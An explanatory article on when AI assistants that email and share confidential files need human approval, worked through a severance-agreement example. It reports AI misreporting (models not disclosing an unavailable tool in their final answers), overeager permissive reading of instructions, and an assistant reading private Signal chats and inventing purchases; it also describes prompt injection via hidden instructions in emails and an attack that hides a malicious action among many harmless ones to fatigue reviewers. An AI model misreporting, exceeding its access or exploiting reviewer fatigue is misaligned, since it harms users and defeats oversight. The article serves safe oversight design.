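# Sending confidential files through an AI assistant: human approval and how it fails

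## Sending a confidential file through an AI assistant, step by step

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that acts for a user through other software such as email, file storage and a web browser. An ordinary chatbot answers a question about a contract with text, but an assistant asked to send the contract to a lawyer may have sent it a minute later. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of assistants that operate real software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that a mistake in a conversation usually affects only the text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or leak a secret.

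The language model inside an assistant only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a program and supplies the details, such as "send this message to this address with this attachment". Software around the model reads the request, runs the program and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next tool call. Sending one file can take a dozen of these rounds.

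Writing the request and running it are separate steps, so software can hold the request in between. An approval gate is a point where software holds the action until a person, or a program that reviews actions, allows it. If a person decides, they use a confirmation prompt, which is a message or screen that describes the held action and lets them allow or refuse it.

Attackers can also reach an assistant through the text its tools return. An assistant receives its user's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email through the same channel, which is why Chen and colleagues call such input "mixed-trust" in their survey. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in an email, file or web page that they expect an assistant to read. The instructions might tell the assistant to forward recent attachments to a new address.

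### What assistants can do unattended

OpenAI launched its always-on assistants, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. The same release let apps start an automation when something changes in them, so an incoming message can start a task when nobody is at the computer. A dot can connect to "over 4,000" apps, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a software vendor's blog post that quotes OpenAI's launch page. When its user hasn't asked for anything, a dot looks for useful work by reading those apps with read-only tools, which cannot send a file. Sending happens in a later step, as in OpenAI's example of a tester's dot that noticed he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

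OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It also turns them on by default for companies with an Enterprise plan. Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

Meta's Muse, released a few weeks before dots, is similar. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser and works across the apps a person uses every day. Each user decides how much access it gets, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Muse proposes an action and a separate system, Sentinel, allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* notes that sending email is one of the actions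 that can require explicit approval.

Anthropic's Claude has been able to send and forward Gmail messages since August 2026, and to upload files to Google Drive. It asks for approval first unless someone changes the setting. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* adds that on Team and Enterprise plans, administrators decide whether members may let these actions run without asking each time. ChatGPT's connected apps work similarly. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email as an action that may need extra review, but for some individual apps users can let ChatGPT carry out supported actions without further prompts. Whether anyone looks at a confidential file before it is sent therefore depends a good deal on a setting that someone chose earlier, probably with a different file in mind.

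### The severance agreement

Suppose a personnel manager asks an assistant to encrypt one employee's severance agreement and send it to the company's outside lawyer, M. Chen. The folder contains three drafts of the agreement and a spreadsheet of other employees' pay. The address book has two entries for M. Chen, one for the lawyer and one for someone who works for a supplier.

To send a confidential file, the assistant has to interpret the request, find the file, read it, choose the recipient, encrypt the file, attach it or create a link, set who may open it, deliver the password or key, and report back. If it makes an error at any of these steps, all the later ones can still look normal.

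Interpreting the request is harder than it looks. Chen and colleagues' survey represents an assistant as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At each step t, the assistant picks an action a based on its internal state h, its latest observation o, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The manager's one-sentence request supplies g but almost none of c. She has not mentioned that the pay sheet must stay where it is, or that only the lawyer should be able to open the agreement, and it would not occur to her to do so. Even "encrypt" is ambiguous, since it could mean a password on the document or an encrypted mail service. The assistant has to fill in the missing constraints, and it typically fails by filling in too few. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model that powers dots, describes a similar problem in coding tasks inside the company. It attributes misaligned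 behaviour in those tasks mostly to overeagerness to finish and too permissive a reading of instructions.

Next, the assistant searches for the file. The search tool returns names and dates, and the most recent file is a reasonable guess that may well be wrong, because the last person to save a draft could have been trying out a figure that nobody had agreed to. The right version may not even be in the folder if the lawyer emailed a revision that morning. The assistant has only what its tools have returned, which may already be out of date. OpenAI deliberately includes such difficulties in its tests of office work, using ambiguous instructions and resources that are easy to confuse, and GPT-6 Astra still disclosed data wrongly in a few per cent of cases.

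The assistant could open the drafts to find out which is which, but whatever it reads can also end up in anything the model writes afterwards. If it opens all four files to be thorough, that includes the other employees' pay. A covering note that calls the package "in line with the two you agreed last year" would then disclose some of that information, even if the spreadsheet itself is never sent. Udinmwen (2026) reports a similar case from programming in *I leaked secrets*. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords.

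Reading is also when a prompt injection takes effect. A severance agreement passes between parties with opposed interests, and any of them could leave a hidden comment in a draft. Recent models resist most such attempts:

- In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks that arrived through outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For dots, OpenAI ran 100 simulations with 500 emails in each, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.
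- Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 selected ones. Given 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one would get through, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Gray Swan figure is probably the one to use for planning. OpenAI generated the attacks in the dots test with a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also uses to train its models to resist injections. A perfect score on that test is therefore weaker evidence of how dots would handle attacks by strangers. Human testers initially found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI rewrote the instructions for when a dot should ask its user, and reports that this fixed the problem in the scenarios it tested.

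Then the assistant has to choose between the two Chens. If the lawyer's entry includes the name of her firm, the word "lawyer" in the request is enough to identify her. If the entries contain only names and addresses, the assistant needs another clue, and the obvious ones can mislead. For example, the manager may write to the supplier every week and to the lawyer twice a year, in which case the address used more often is the wrong one. Nothing later in the process corrects this mistake. Encryption makes a file unreadable without the right password or key, but an assistant that has chosen the supplier will give the supplier that password or key.

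The assistant may also attach the unencrypted original by mistake, because encrypting a file usually creates a second file beside it with nearly the same name. The manager sees an attachment with the expected name and has little reason to open it.

An attachment puts a copy in the recipient's mailbox, while a link leaves the file in the company's storage, where the sender can still change who has access. But with a link, the assistant can make two new mistakes. It can share the folder instead of the file, which gives the recipient all three drafts and the pay sheet. It can also let anyone who has the link open it, perhaps because a stricter setting produced an error and the looser one did not. The two settings may be one line apart in a sharing menu. Chen and colleagues observe that a small icon or checkbox can have disproportionate consequences, and that the risk depends on how the assistant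 operates the software. An assistant that uses a mouse and keyboard can misclick. Sending commands directly to the storage service avoids this, though a single command may affect far more than a click would.

The password still has to reach the lawyer, and the assistant already has an email to her open. It can complete the task as the manager worded it by putting the password in that email, or in a second one to the same address a moment later. But then anyone who can read that mailbox has both the locked file and its password, including the wrong Chen if the file was sent to the wrong person.

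Last, the assistant reports back to the user, for example with "I've encrypted the agreement and sent it to M. Chen." Any part of that report may be false, and it is the only account of the job that many users will read. OpenAI tests for a simple kind of false report by giving a model a task that needs a search tool, making the tool unavailable, and checking whether the final answer discloses this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it in 77.8% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions that its products include to discourage such misreporting, so neither figure measures how often it happens in ordinary use. This large improvement offers only limited protection for the severance agreement, because an assistant that has picked the wrong Chen without detecting the mistake will still report success.

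### How often people make the same mistake

People send files to the wrong person too. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the category "data emailed to incorrect recipient" for any reported case of an email containing personal data going to the wrong address. This was the most common type of incident that organisations reported in 2023, with 1,744 cases, or 16% of the total, according to Beyond Encryption, a vendor that repeats the ICO's data. There were 1,267 reported cases of unauthorised access and 1,230 of ransomware.

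Misdirected email remained the most common type of incident in 2024. In the first quarter it made up 18% of 2,970 incidents, or about 535, according to the law firm Chubb Bulleid's *ICO Statistics on Data Security Incidents*. For October to December, Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) puts the share at 21% and attributes the errors to hurried office work and email programs that complete an address after a few letters. In Guernsey, a much smaller jurisdiction, misdirected email was again the most common type among 61 breaches in the last quarter of 2025, according to the ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. The island's regulator found the same for the first quarter of 2026.

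The ICO advises caution in reading 16%, 18% and 21% as a rising trend, because the way it enters data changes over time and its staff assign each incident to whichever type fits best. It also points out that its figures cover only incidents that someone discovered and reported. They would miss, for example, a severance agreement sent to the wrong supplier, who deleted it without telling anyone. More important for a comparison with assistants, nobody knows how many emails with personal data went to the right address. The figures therefore show that emailing data to the wrong address is the most common reported mistake, but they don't give the error rate per message needed to tell whether an assistant does better or worse than the manager would have done herself.

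The ICO's definition depends on the data and the address, regardless of who or what sent the email. The totals would therefore combine emails that an assistant misdirects with those that a person misdirects.

### Leaks that users of assistants have reported

The public evidence on assistants consists mostly of individual cases. Several from the autumn of 2026 concern Muse. In October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that sensitive chat logs were open to the public and could be found without hacking skill.

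A month later, Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), based on internal posts by Meta employees. Muse had been doing things nobody had asked for, and some employees worried that it could be mixing up conversations between different accounts and exposing private data, though the posts do not establish that this happened. Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, summarises more definite complaints that Muse had read chats on the encrypted messaging service Signal, posted bank balances and invented purchases. Meta said these were isolated incidents.

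The Signal case is the most instructive for someone with a file to protect. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes an employee who received a reminder from Muse on her personal phone to answer a message from her sister. Signal encrypts messages between devices, so Muse presumably read this one after one of her devices had decrypted it. Ma does not report that any outsider received anything. The employee was alarmed that Muse had read the message at all, which an approval gate on outgoing mail would not have prevented.

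## Which steps need a person's approval

The severance job can take a dozen tool calls, and software could hold any of them until the manager approves it. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of Amazon's design advice for companies that build assistants, sorts actions into three tiers. The assistant carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It carries out medium-risk actions but tells an operator. It needs explicit approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible.

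*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses much the same tests: whether anyone can undo the action, and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Neither scheme accounts for what the person adds. If the manager can't tell from the prompt whether an action is right, her approval protects nothing, however serious the mistake. Where to require approval also depends on how clear her request was and what she knows that the assistant doesn't.

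### Five criteria

An approval step is most useful just before the manager's last chance to stop the file. She can delete a draft at any time, but once the email is sent, she can usually only ask the recipient to delete it, although some email services let her cancel within a few seconds. She can close a link after sharing it, but that doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes that an assistant stop asking for approval of recoverable actions after enough approvals in a row. One rejection resets the count, so on average a person would approve 202 edits to documentation, or 965 changes to business logic, before the prompts stopped. The exemption never covers actions that nobody can reverse, even if the assistant has sent a hundred files correctly, because a clean record does not make those actions easier to reverse.

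Mistakes do more damage when the data is sensitive, and many people refuse to let an assistant near it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 61.7% would never give an assistant access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. 98.1% were more willing to allow an action that only reads. That is too lenient for a confidential file, because an assistant that reads the pay sheet can repeat its contents in the covering note. The sheet needs protection both when the assistant opens it and when something is sent.

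Whether a step needs approval also depends on whether the file leaves the organisation. Inside the company, an administrator can withdraw access and a manager can tell a colleague to delete a file, but neither controls a supplier's mailbox. An internal mistake can still do more harm. If an employee's severance agreement went to the wrong person, a teammate would learn more from it than a supplier who had never heard of the employee.

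An unclear request makes a mistake more likely, and the assistant can often prevent one by asking a question early in the job. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models when an assistant should look for the answer itself. In the model, the assistant should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. While the person is away, it should keep searching as long as the wait and interruption that another search is expected to save outweigh the effort of searching. In one worked example, it stops searching after five failures. For the two Chens, a search of old correspondence might well turn up the name of the law firm and make the question unnecessary.

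Finally, the person may know something that the assistant will not find. *SEAM* (2026) tested assistants on jobs in which the request looked harmless but a fact elsewhere on the computer made the action harmful. When that fact was in an email that the job did not require them to open, assistants opened it in 0% of runs in one condition and 6% in another, and took the harmful action in 98.7% and 92.7% of runs, respectively. A DeepSeek model that reasoned before acting opened the email in 48% of runs. It did harm in 14% of those runs, compared with 88% of the runs in which it had not opened the email.

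The manager may have heard by phone that the lawyer changed firms on Friday. If so, she can catch the mistake when the approval prompt shows the old firm's address. A colleague covering for her who hadn't heard about the move would see a plausible name and approve the request.

### Sorting the steps of the severance job

Applied to the running example, the criteria leave most steps free and put the waiting near the end.

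| Step | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Run, but ask if two readings would lead to different results | The assistant has not yet done anything, and a question is cheap |
| Find the file | Run | A search changes nothing and stays inside the company |
| Read the three drafts | Run and log | The job requires it, and a log shows later what the assistant knew |
| Read the pay sheet | Wait | The job does not require it, and its contents could leak into the email |
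| Choose the recipient | Run, but ask if both entries fit | Only the manager knows whom she meant |
| Encrypt the file | Run and log | Software can test the result more reliably than she can |
| Attach the file, or create a link that nobody else can open yet | Run and log | She can still delete either one |
| Open the link to an outsider | Wait | From this moment the outsider can download the file |
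| Send the email | Wait | She cannot get an attachment back |
| Deliver the password | Wait | The password makes the file readable |
| Report back | Run and log | The report changes nothing, and the log lets her check it |

A serious risk does not always require a person's approval, and encryption is an example. Sending the unencrypted original would be a serious mistake, but the manager would have to open the attachment to notice, and few people open it. A program can try to open the file without a password and stop the job if the file opens.

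The pay sheet might not need a prompt either. If no job of this kind ever requires the sheet, a standing rule (a permission or prohibition set in advance) can block the assistant's access to it.

Sending the password should require separate approval because it usually goes out after the file. Suppose the assistant has emailed the agreement to the wrong Chen, a supplier instead of the lawyer. The supplier can't open the file without the password, so the manager can still prevent the disclosure. If the assistant asks her to approve the email and the password at the same time, she has no new information when she decides about the password. If it waits until the lawyer confirms that she received the file, the manager has evidence that it reached the right person.

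An ordinary job would then interrupt the manager twice, once to approve the email and any link, and once to approve sending the password. If the assistant couldn't tell which Chen was meant, it would also have to ask.

### What a gate is worth

Expected loss can also help decide whether to run an action or wait for approval. If p is the chance that the action is wrong and L is the loss if it is, then running it without approval has an expected loss of pL.

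With a gate, someone pays the cost of a review, c, every time. The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d, so an expected loss of p(1 − d)L remains. The reviewer will also refuse some correct actions. If this happens with probability f and each refusal costs b in delay and repeated work, it adds (1 − p)·f·b. The gate is worth having if the loss without it is larger than all the costs with it:

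pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)·f·b

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives the rule: ask if

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b**

This kind of reasoning dates back to at least 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, asked the user if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and went ahead without asking if it was above both. Horvitz did not separately account for users answering wrongly, but this omission hardly matters for calendar entries.

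*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for mistakes by the reviewer. It recommends review if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that a figure is already correct and r is the chance that it is still wrong after review. Replacing q with 1 − p and r with p(1 − d) gives p·d·L > c. The rule should also include the loss from refusing correct work, because a reviewer can reach a perfect detection rate by refusing everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly argues that an approval screen has not succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals by encouraging people to reject everything.

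Each of the five criteria raises one variable in the rule. Sensitive data, an outside recipient and an irreversible step raise L. An unclear request raises p, and knowledge held only by the person raises d.

Suppose that one send in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01), that a review takes a dollar's worth of the manager's time, and that she refuses one correct send in ten, at a cost of $5 each time. The right-hand side of the rule is then $1 + 0.99 × 0.1 × $5, or about $1.50.

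| Action | L | d | Expected loss prevented (p·d·L) | Cost of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agreement outside, reviewer fairly attentive | $50,000 | 0.17 | $85 | $1.50 |
| Send the agreement outside, reviewer inattentive | $50,000 | 0.05 | $25 | $1.50 |
| Share a routine file internally | $100 | 0.17 | $0.17 | $1.50 |

Experiments on why people approve without checking have produced rates as low as both values of d. Designers often assume much higher rates. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a company can deploy an assistant, assumes in its main analysis that human review succeeds 90% of the time. Lowering that to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies examined met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

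For the severance agreement, the approval gate would pay for itself if the manager caught just one mistake in 330. But at d = 0.17, meaning she catches 17% of mistakes, it prevents only $85 of the $500 expected loss, leaving $415. Improving the review is therefore worth much more than debating whether to have one. If she spent ten dollars' worth of time opening the attachment and checking the address, and this raised d to 0.5, the gate would prevent $250 of the loss.

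The rule also shows how reliable an assistant must be to do without the gate. At d = 0.17, the gate on a $50,000 file is worthwhile unless p is below about 1 in 5,700. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* gives a standard approximation for checking this: after n independent trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Showing that p is low enough would therefore take about 17,000 sends without a mistake, or more than thirty years for a manager who sends ten such files a week.

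If the reviewer catches every mistake and never refuses correct work, the assistant should ask for approval when p > c/L, where p is the chance that it is wrong, c is the burden of a review and L is the harm from a mistake. If the harm is four times the burden, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure, the threshold that *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses in its tests. Writing this rule down does not ensure that an assistant can apply it. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the right choice in 62.0% of cases. Stating the harm and burden in its instructions barely helped, but stating them and letting it reason first raised this to 78.8%.

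### What needless prompts cost

In practice, d varies with how many other prompts the manager has seen that day, because people who approve one harmless request after another stop reading them.

Suppose each needless prompt lowers d for the severance agreement by one percentage point. With p = 0.01 and L = $50,000, that reduction costs $5, more than three times the prompt's direct cost of $1.50. If the assistant asked for approval at a dozen harmless steps, d would fall from 0.17 to 0.05, and the approval step for the severance agreement would lose $60 of its $85 value.

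Counting lost attention changes which borderline actions need approval. For an internal share that could do $3,000 of damage, an approval gate would prevent $5.10 of expected loss and cost $1.50, so the rule alone would call for one. Lost attention adds $5, bringing the cost to $6.50, which is more than the loss prevented. The share should run without approval, with an entry in the log.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated human review of 125 actions by a coding assistant, many chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 prompts, then became two percentage points less reliable with each prompt until reliability reached 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the 64% that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some dangerous actions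 ran without review.

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in roughly this way. In the simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time when the software stopped most routine actions for review. When the software stopped about a quarter of them, the attack failed until there were around a hundred harmless actions.

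Some people respond to constant prompts by turning them off, which reduces d to zero for the important prompts too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of assistants damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### Why "confidential" does not settle the question

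A company might hope to avoid all this arithmetic with a simple policy: ask before sending anything marked confidential. But the severance agreement is confidential and still has to reach the lawyer. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, offers a better way to think about such cases. In her theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that personal information flows appropriately, which is different from keeping it secret. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, such as a workplace or a hospital. To judge it, one has to specify five things:

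- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* illustrates the idea with a health record. Many patients would not mind if their doctor shared it with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold it to a marketing company, even though the record is equally private in both cases.

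In the running example, the manager sends an employee's departure agreement to the company's lawyer, in confidence, for legal advice. Sending it to the supplier instead would be wrong. It would also be wrong to send it to the lawyer on different terms, for instance as a model for another client's contracts. Sending it to the employee is fine, since the employee has to sign it.

The label "confidential" specifies the type of information but not the other four. A policy based on the label therefore requires approval too often, for example every month when the payroll file goes to the payroll provider. It also misses unmarked items, such as a calendar invitation called "Exit terms" with the employee's name in it, which could reveal the whole matter to a team that shares a calendar.

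A more useful policy would require a person's approval when any of the five is missing or unusual. The monthly payroll file could go to the usual provider at the usual address without approval, because software can check the details against a standing rule, leaving very little chance of error. If the address were new, the file would wait until someone approved it.

Contextual integrity gives the assistant a list of things to check, but it can't always supply the answers. Nissenbaum notes that norms may be implicit, change over time and hold only locally. For example, a company might have an unwritten rule against telling its finance team about a departure before the employee's last day, and the assistant would have to learn that rule from someone.

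*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such help. Each of its 125 workplace scenarios included four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. The nine models each made at least one improper disclosure in between 15.8% and 50.9% of cases. Models that passed on more of the needed information also tended to disclose more of what they should have withheld.

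GPT-5 disclosed something improper in 36% of messages to superiors and about 42% of messages to colleagues at the same level, but in 17% of messages to outsiders. Newer models have since replaced all nine models tested, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern is still a reason not to treat internal messages as safe. Messages to outsiders also carry risk. Grok-3 was prone to disclose internal drafts to them, and the severance folder contains three such drafts.

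### Approving the plan, each step or the send

If a person's only approval comes just before the files are sent, a mistake the assistant made at the start wastes all the work done since. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise existing assistants on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants typically read from the first step until they found the mistake. They corrected it and waited while the assistant redid the rest.

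The researchers turned this behaviour into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total time. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j. The expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing + V(m − 1)]

V(k) is the expected time from a verified step k to the end, given the best choice of later checks. The program starts at the last step, which is always checked, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position. The model assumes that one mistake spoils everything after it, so ten steps at 90% accuracy each would all succeed only about 35% of the time.

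In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated assistants that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person supervised every task twice, once with checks at the end and once with checks at the model's checkpoints. The researchers fixed the assistants' speed and mistakes in advance, so only the timing of the checks differed.

Checking along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the job take 4.5% longer. Each check took 38% less time because there was less to look through. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred this method.

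These results are good evidence about wasted time but weak evidence about disclosure. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look carefully. The model assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will see that it is wrong (d = 1). It also counts only lost time and assumes that the assistant can always redo a step, but redoing a step can't reverse a disclosure. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the assistant is.

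Under the model, a more reliable assistant needs far fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step job, the model placed checks at almost every step when each was 70% reliable, but only one, at the end, when each was 99% reliable. A single check at the end is fine for a shopping cart, because nobody has paid yet. In the severance job, the email has already gone by the end, so the check has to come just before the email is sent.

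Having the manager approve a plan at the start would catch a misunderstanding before it wasted any work, and catching mistakes early brings large savings. But the assistant writes the plan before it has opened the folder or the address book. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that some important information appears only after an assistant has formed its plan or a tool has run. The manager would approve "encrypt the agreement and send it to M. Chen" without knowing that there are two Chens and three drafts.

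A person who must approve every step sees all the details, but they are scattered over a dozen prompts. Most of the prompts concern steps that she could not judge or would not need to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that reviewers with limited time scrutinize each case less when they must review every case.

One argument for spreading some reviews through the job is that an unnoticed mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this using h for the expected harm from an unreviewed action, c for the cost of a review and β for how strongly one mistake leads to others. If h is smaller than c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), as long as this is between 0 and 1. In its example, where h is a third of c, a person should review about a fifth of the actions. However, the model treats all actions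 alike, so it doesn't help in choosing which ones to review. In the severance job, an approval prompt before the assistant opens the pay sheet prevents a later leak, while one before it searches the folder prevents almost nothing.

That leaves the send as the natural place for the main approval step. The file, the address and the access settings all exist by then, and the assistant can redo the earlier steps quickly. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found similar arrangements in its analysis of 73,093 posts by users of OpenClaw, an assistant that many people run on their own computers. Users who found its work useful tended to set limits before a run or check the results afterwards. They complained when it asked again about something they had already approved, or asked where they could not answer. One user kept a single approval step, for outgoing messages, under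 the rule that "nothing sends without a human."

### Whose approval counts

The manager made the request, so she knows which Chen and which draft she meant. She may not know whether the company lets this lawyer see severance terms. The data owner, the person responsible for the company's personnel files, is more likely to know that. In Nissenbaum's framework, the manager can confirm the recipient, while the data owner can confirm the conditions for sharing the file.

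One prompt is sometimes enough to use both the owner's and the manager's knowledge. For example, the owner can decide in advance that the company's outside lawyers may receive severance agreements, and leave the manager to approve each transfer. If no rule covers the recipient, the owner should decide.

It is easy to set L too low because the employee, who has the most to lose, usually has no say. The manager spends her own time on the review, while much of the loss from a wrong send would fall on someone else. A company that counts only its own legal bills will underestimate how many gates it needs.

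A company could require two people to approve sending the files that would do the most damage in the wrong hands. If each person catches a wrong send with probability d and they judge independently, at least one of them catches it with probability 1 − (1 − d)². At d = 0.17, that probability is 0.31, and the second person reduces the expected loss on the severance agreement by a further $71. At d = 0.05, the further reduction is about $24.

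Two approvers' mistakes are probably not independent. People who see the same screen tend to miss the same things, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. A second approver is most useful when they know something the first does not, as with the manager and the data owner.

Approvals also cause delays. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design in which several supervisors approve a robot's riskier actions, suggests that the delay may come mainly from waiting for people to respond, with little from the cryptography that verifies their approvals. If delaying the severance agreement by half a day costs $50, a second approver is still worthwhile at d = 0.17 but not at d = 0.05, so one careful approver is a better investment than two careless ones.

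Someone also has to decide what happens when an approver does not answer. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a secondary reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a confidential file, the safe default is to leave it unsent. A secondary reviewer keeps the job moving but may not know, for example, that there are two people named Chen. AWS also advises recording who approved each action, when and why, so that a secondary reviewer's approval is at least visible later.

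An approval should cover only what the approver saw. *AuthGuard-R* ties each high-risk approval to one robot, one version of its mission, a defined scope and an expiry time. Approval to send the severance agreement would similarly be tied to one version of the file, one address and a deadline. If the lawyer's revision arrives after the manager has approved the file, the assistant has to ask the manager again before sending the new version.

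## Encryption, recipient keys and passwords

The manager told the assistant to encrypt the severance agreement but didn't say how. The assistant could encrypt the file with the lawyer's key, put it in a password-protected archive, or leave it in company storage and share a link that only the lawyer's account can open. All three methods stop strangers from reading the file, but they differ in what happens if the assistant has picked the wrong M. Chen and in how long the manager has to notice the mistake.

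### Three ways to lock the agreement

In public-key encryption, each person has a pair of keys. The lawyer gives her public key to anyone and keeps her private key on her own device. Only the private key can decrypt what someone encrypts with the public key. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, a post for the messaging service Signal, Yen (2026) compares this to a locked mailbox with a slot. Anyone who knows the address can drop a letter in, but only the owner can take it out.

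Programs rarely encrypt a whole file this way. OpenPGP, a long-established standard for encrypted email and files that Wouters, Huigens and colleagues set out in *RFC 9580*, uses two layers:

1. The program generates a random key for this one file.
2. It encrypts the agreement with that file key.
3. It encrypts the file key with the lawyer's public key and puts the result in front of the encrypted agreement.
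4. The lawyer's program uses her private key to recover the file key, and the file key to open the agreement.

To add a recipient, the program only has to encrypt the small file key once more. The manager should normally be one of the recipients, because otherwise she can't open the encrypted copy. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, a study of the encryption program PGP 5.0, Whitten and Tygar (1999) warned that people wrongly assume they can always open what they have encrypted, because an ordinary key both locks and unlocks.

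A password-protected archive is convenient for outsiders because the lawyer doesn't need a key. The program calculates the encryption key from the password, so the archive is only as strong as the password. Anyone who has the archive can try guesses on their own computer for as long as they like. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, and a computer making a billion guesses a second can try them all in three and a half minutes.

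Wouters and colleagues recommend a calculation called Argon2, which uses a lot of memory for every guess. If Argon2 cut the rate to ten guesses a second, the same search would take about 660 years on one machine, or eight months on a thousand. A random password of twenty letters and digits would take too long to guess at either speed. The assistant should therefore use a random password generator rather than make up a password from the employee's name and start date.

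With an access-controlled link, the storage service checks which account a visitor has signed in to before it opens the agreement. The service usually holds the encryption keys, so it could read the agreement too.

| | Lawyer's public key | Password-protected archive | Access-controlled link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the file | Whoever has the matching private key | Whoever has or guesses the password | Whoever signs in to a permitted account |
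| What the assistant must get right | Whose key it is | A strong password and a safe way to deliver it | The account and the access setting |
| If it picks the wrong Chen throughout | He can read the file at once | He can read it once the password arrives | He can read it until someone closes access |
| Whether the mail or storage provider can read it | No | Only if the password also passes through its systems | Usually yes |

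### A correct lock for the wrong Chen

If the assistant sends the agreement to the supplier by mistake and encrypts it with the supplier's public key instead of the lawyer's, the encryption works but the supplier can read the file. He couldn't open it if the assistant had used the lawyer's key and got only the email address wrong. But mail programs usually look up the key by the address, so choosing the wrong contact tends to cause both errors.

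Software has become good at checking that a key belongs to an address or a phone number. Signal users could always do this by hand, by comparing a long "safety number" in person or through another channel. In August 2026 Signal added an automatic check. It logs every key change, and the lawyer's app regularly looks up her entry in the log, so the app would detect a key that wasn't hers. Outside auditors sign each version of the log, which prevents Signal from showing the lawyer one version and the manager another.

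According to Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm and one of the auditors, the app requires signatures from three auditors, none more than seven days old. An attacker who controlled the server could therefore show a false log for at most a week before warnings appeared. This limit doesn't protect a file sent before the warnings appear, but the attack is unlikely. Yen writes that it would take an outsider who could get past a major cloud provider's security, or a privileged insider with a specific target.

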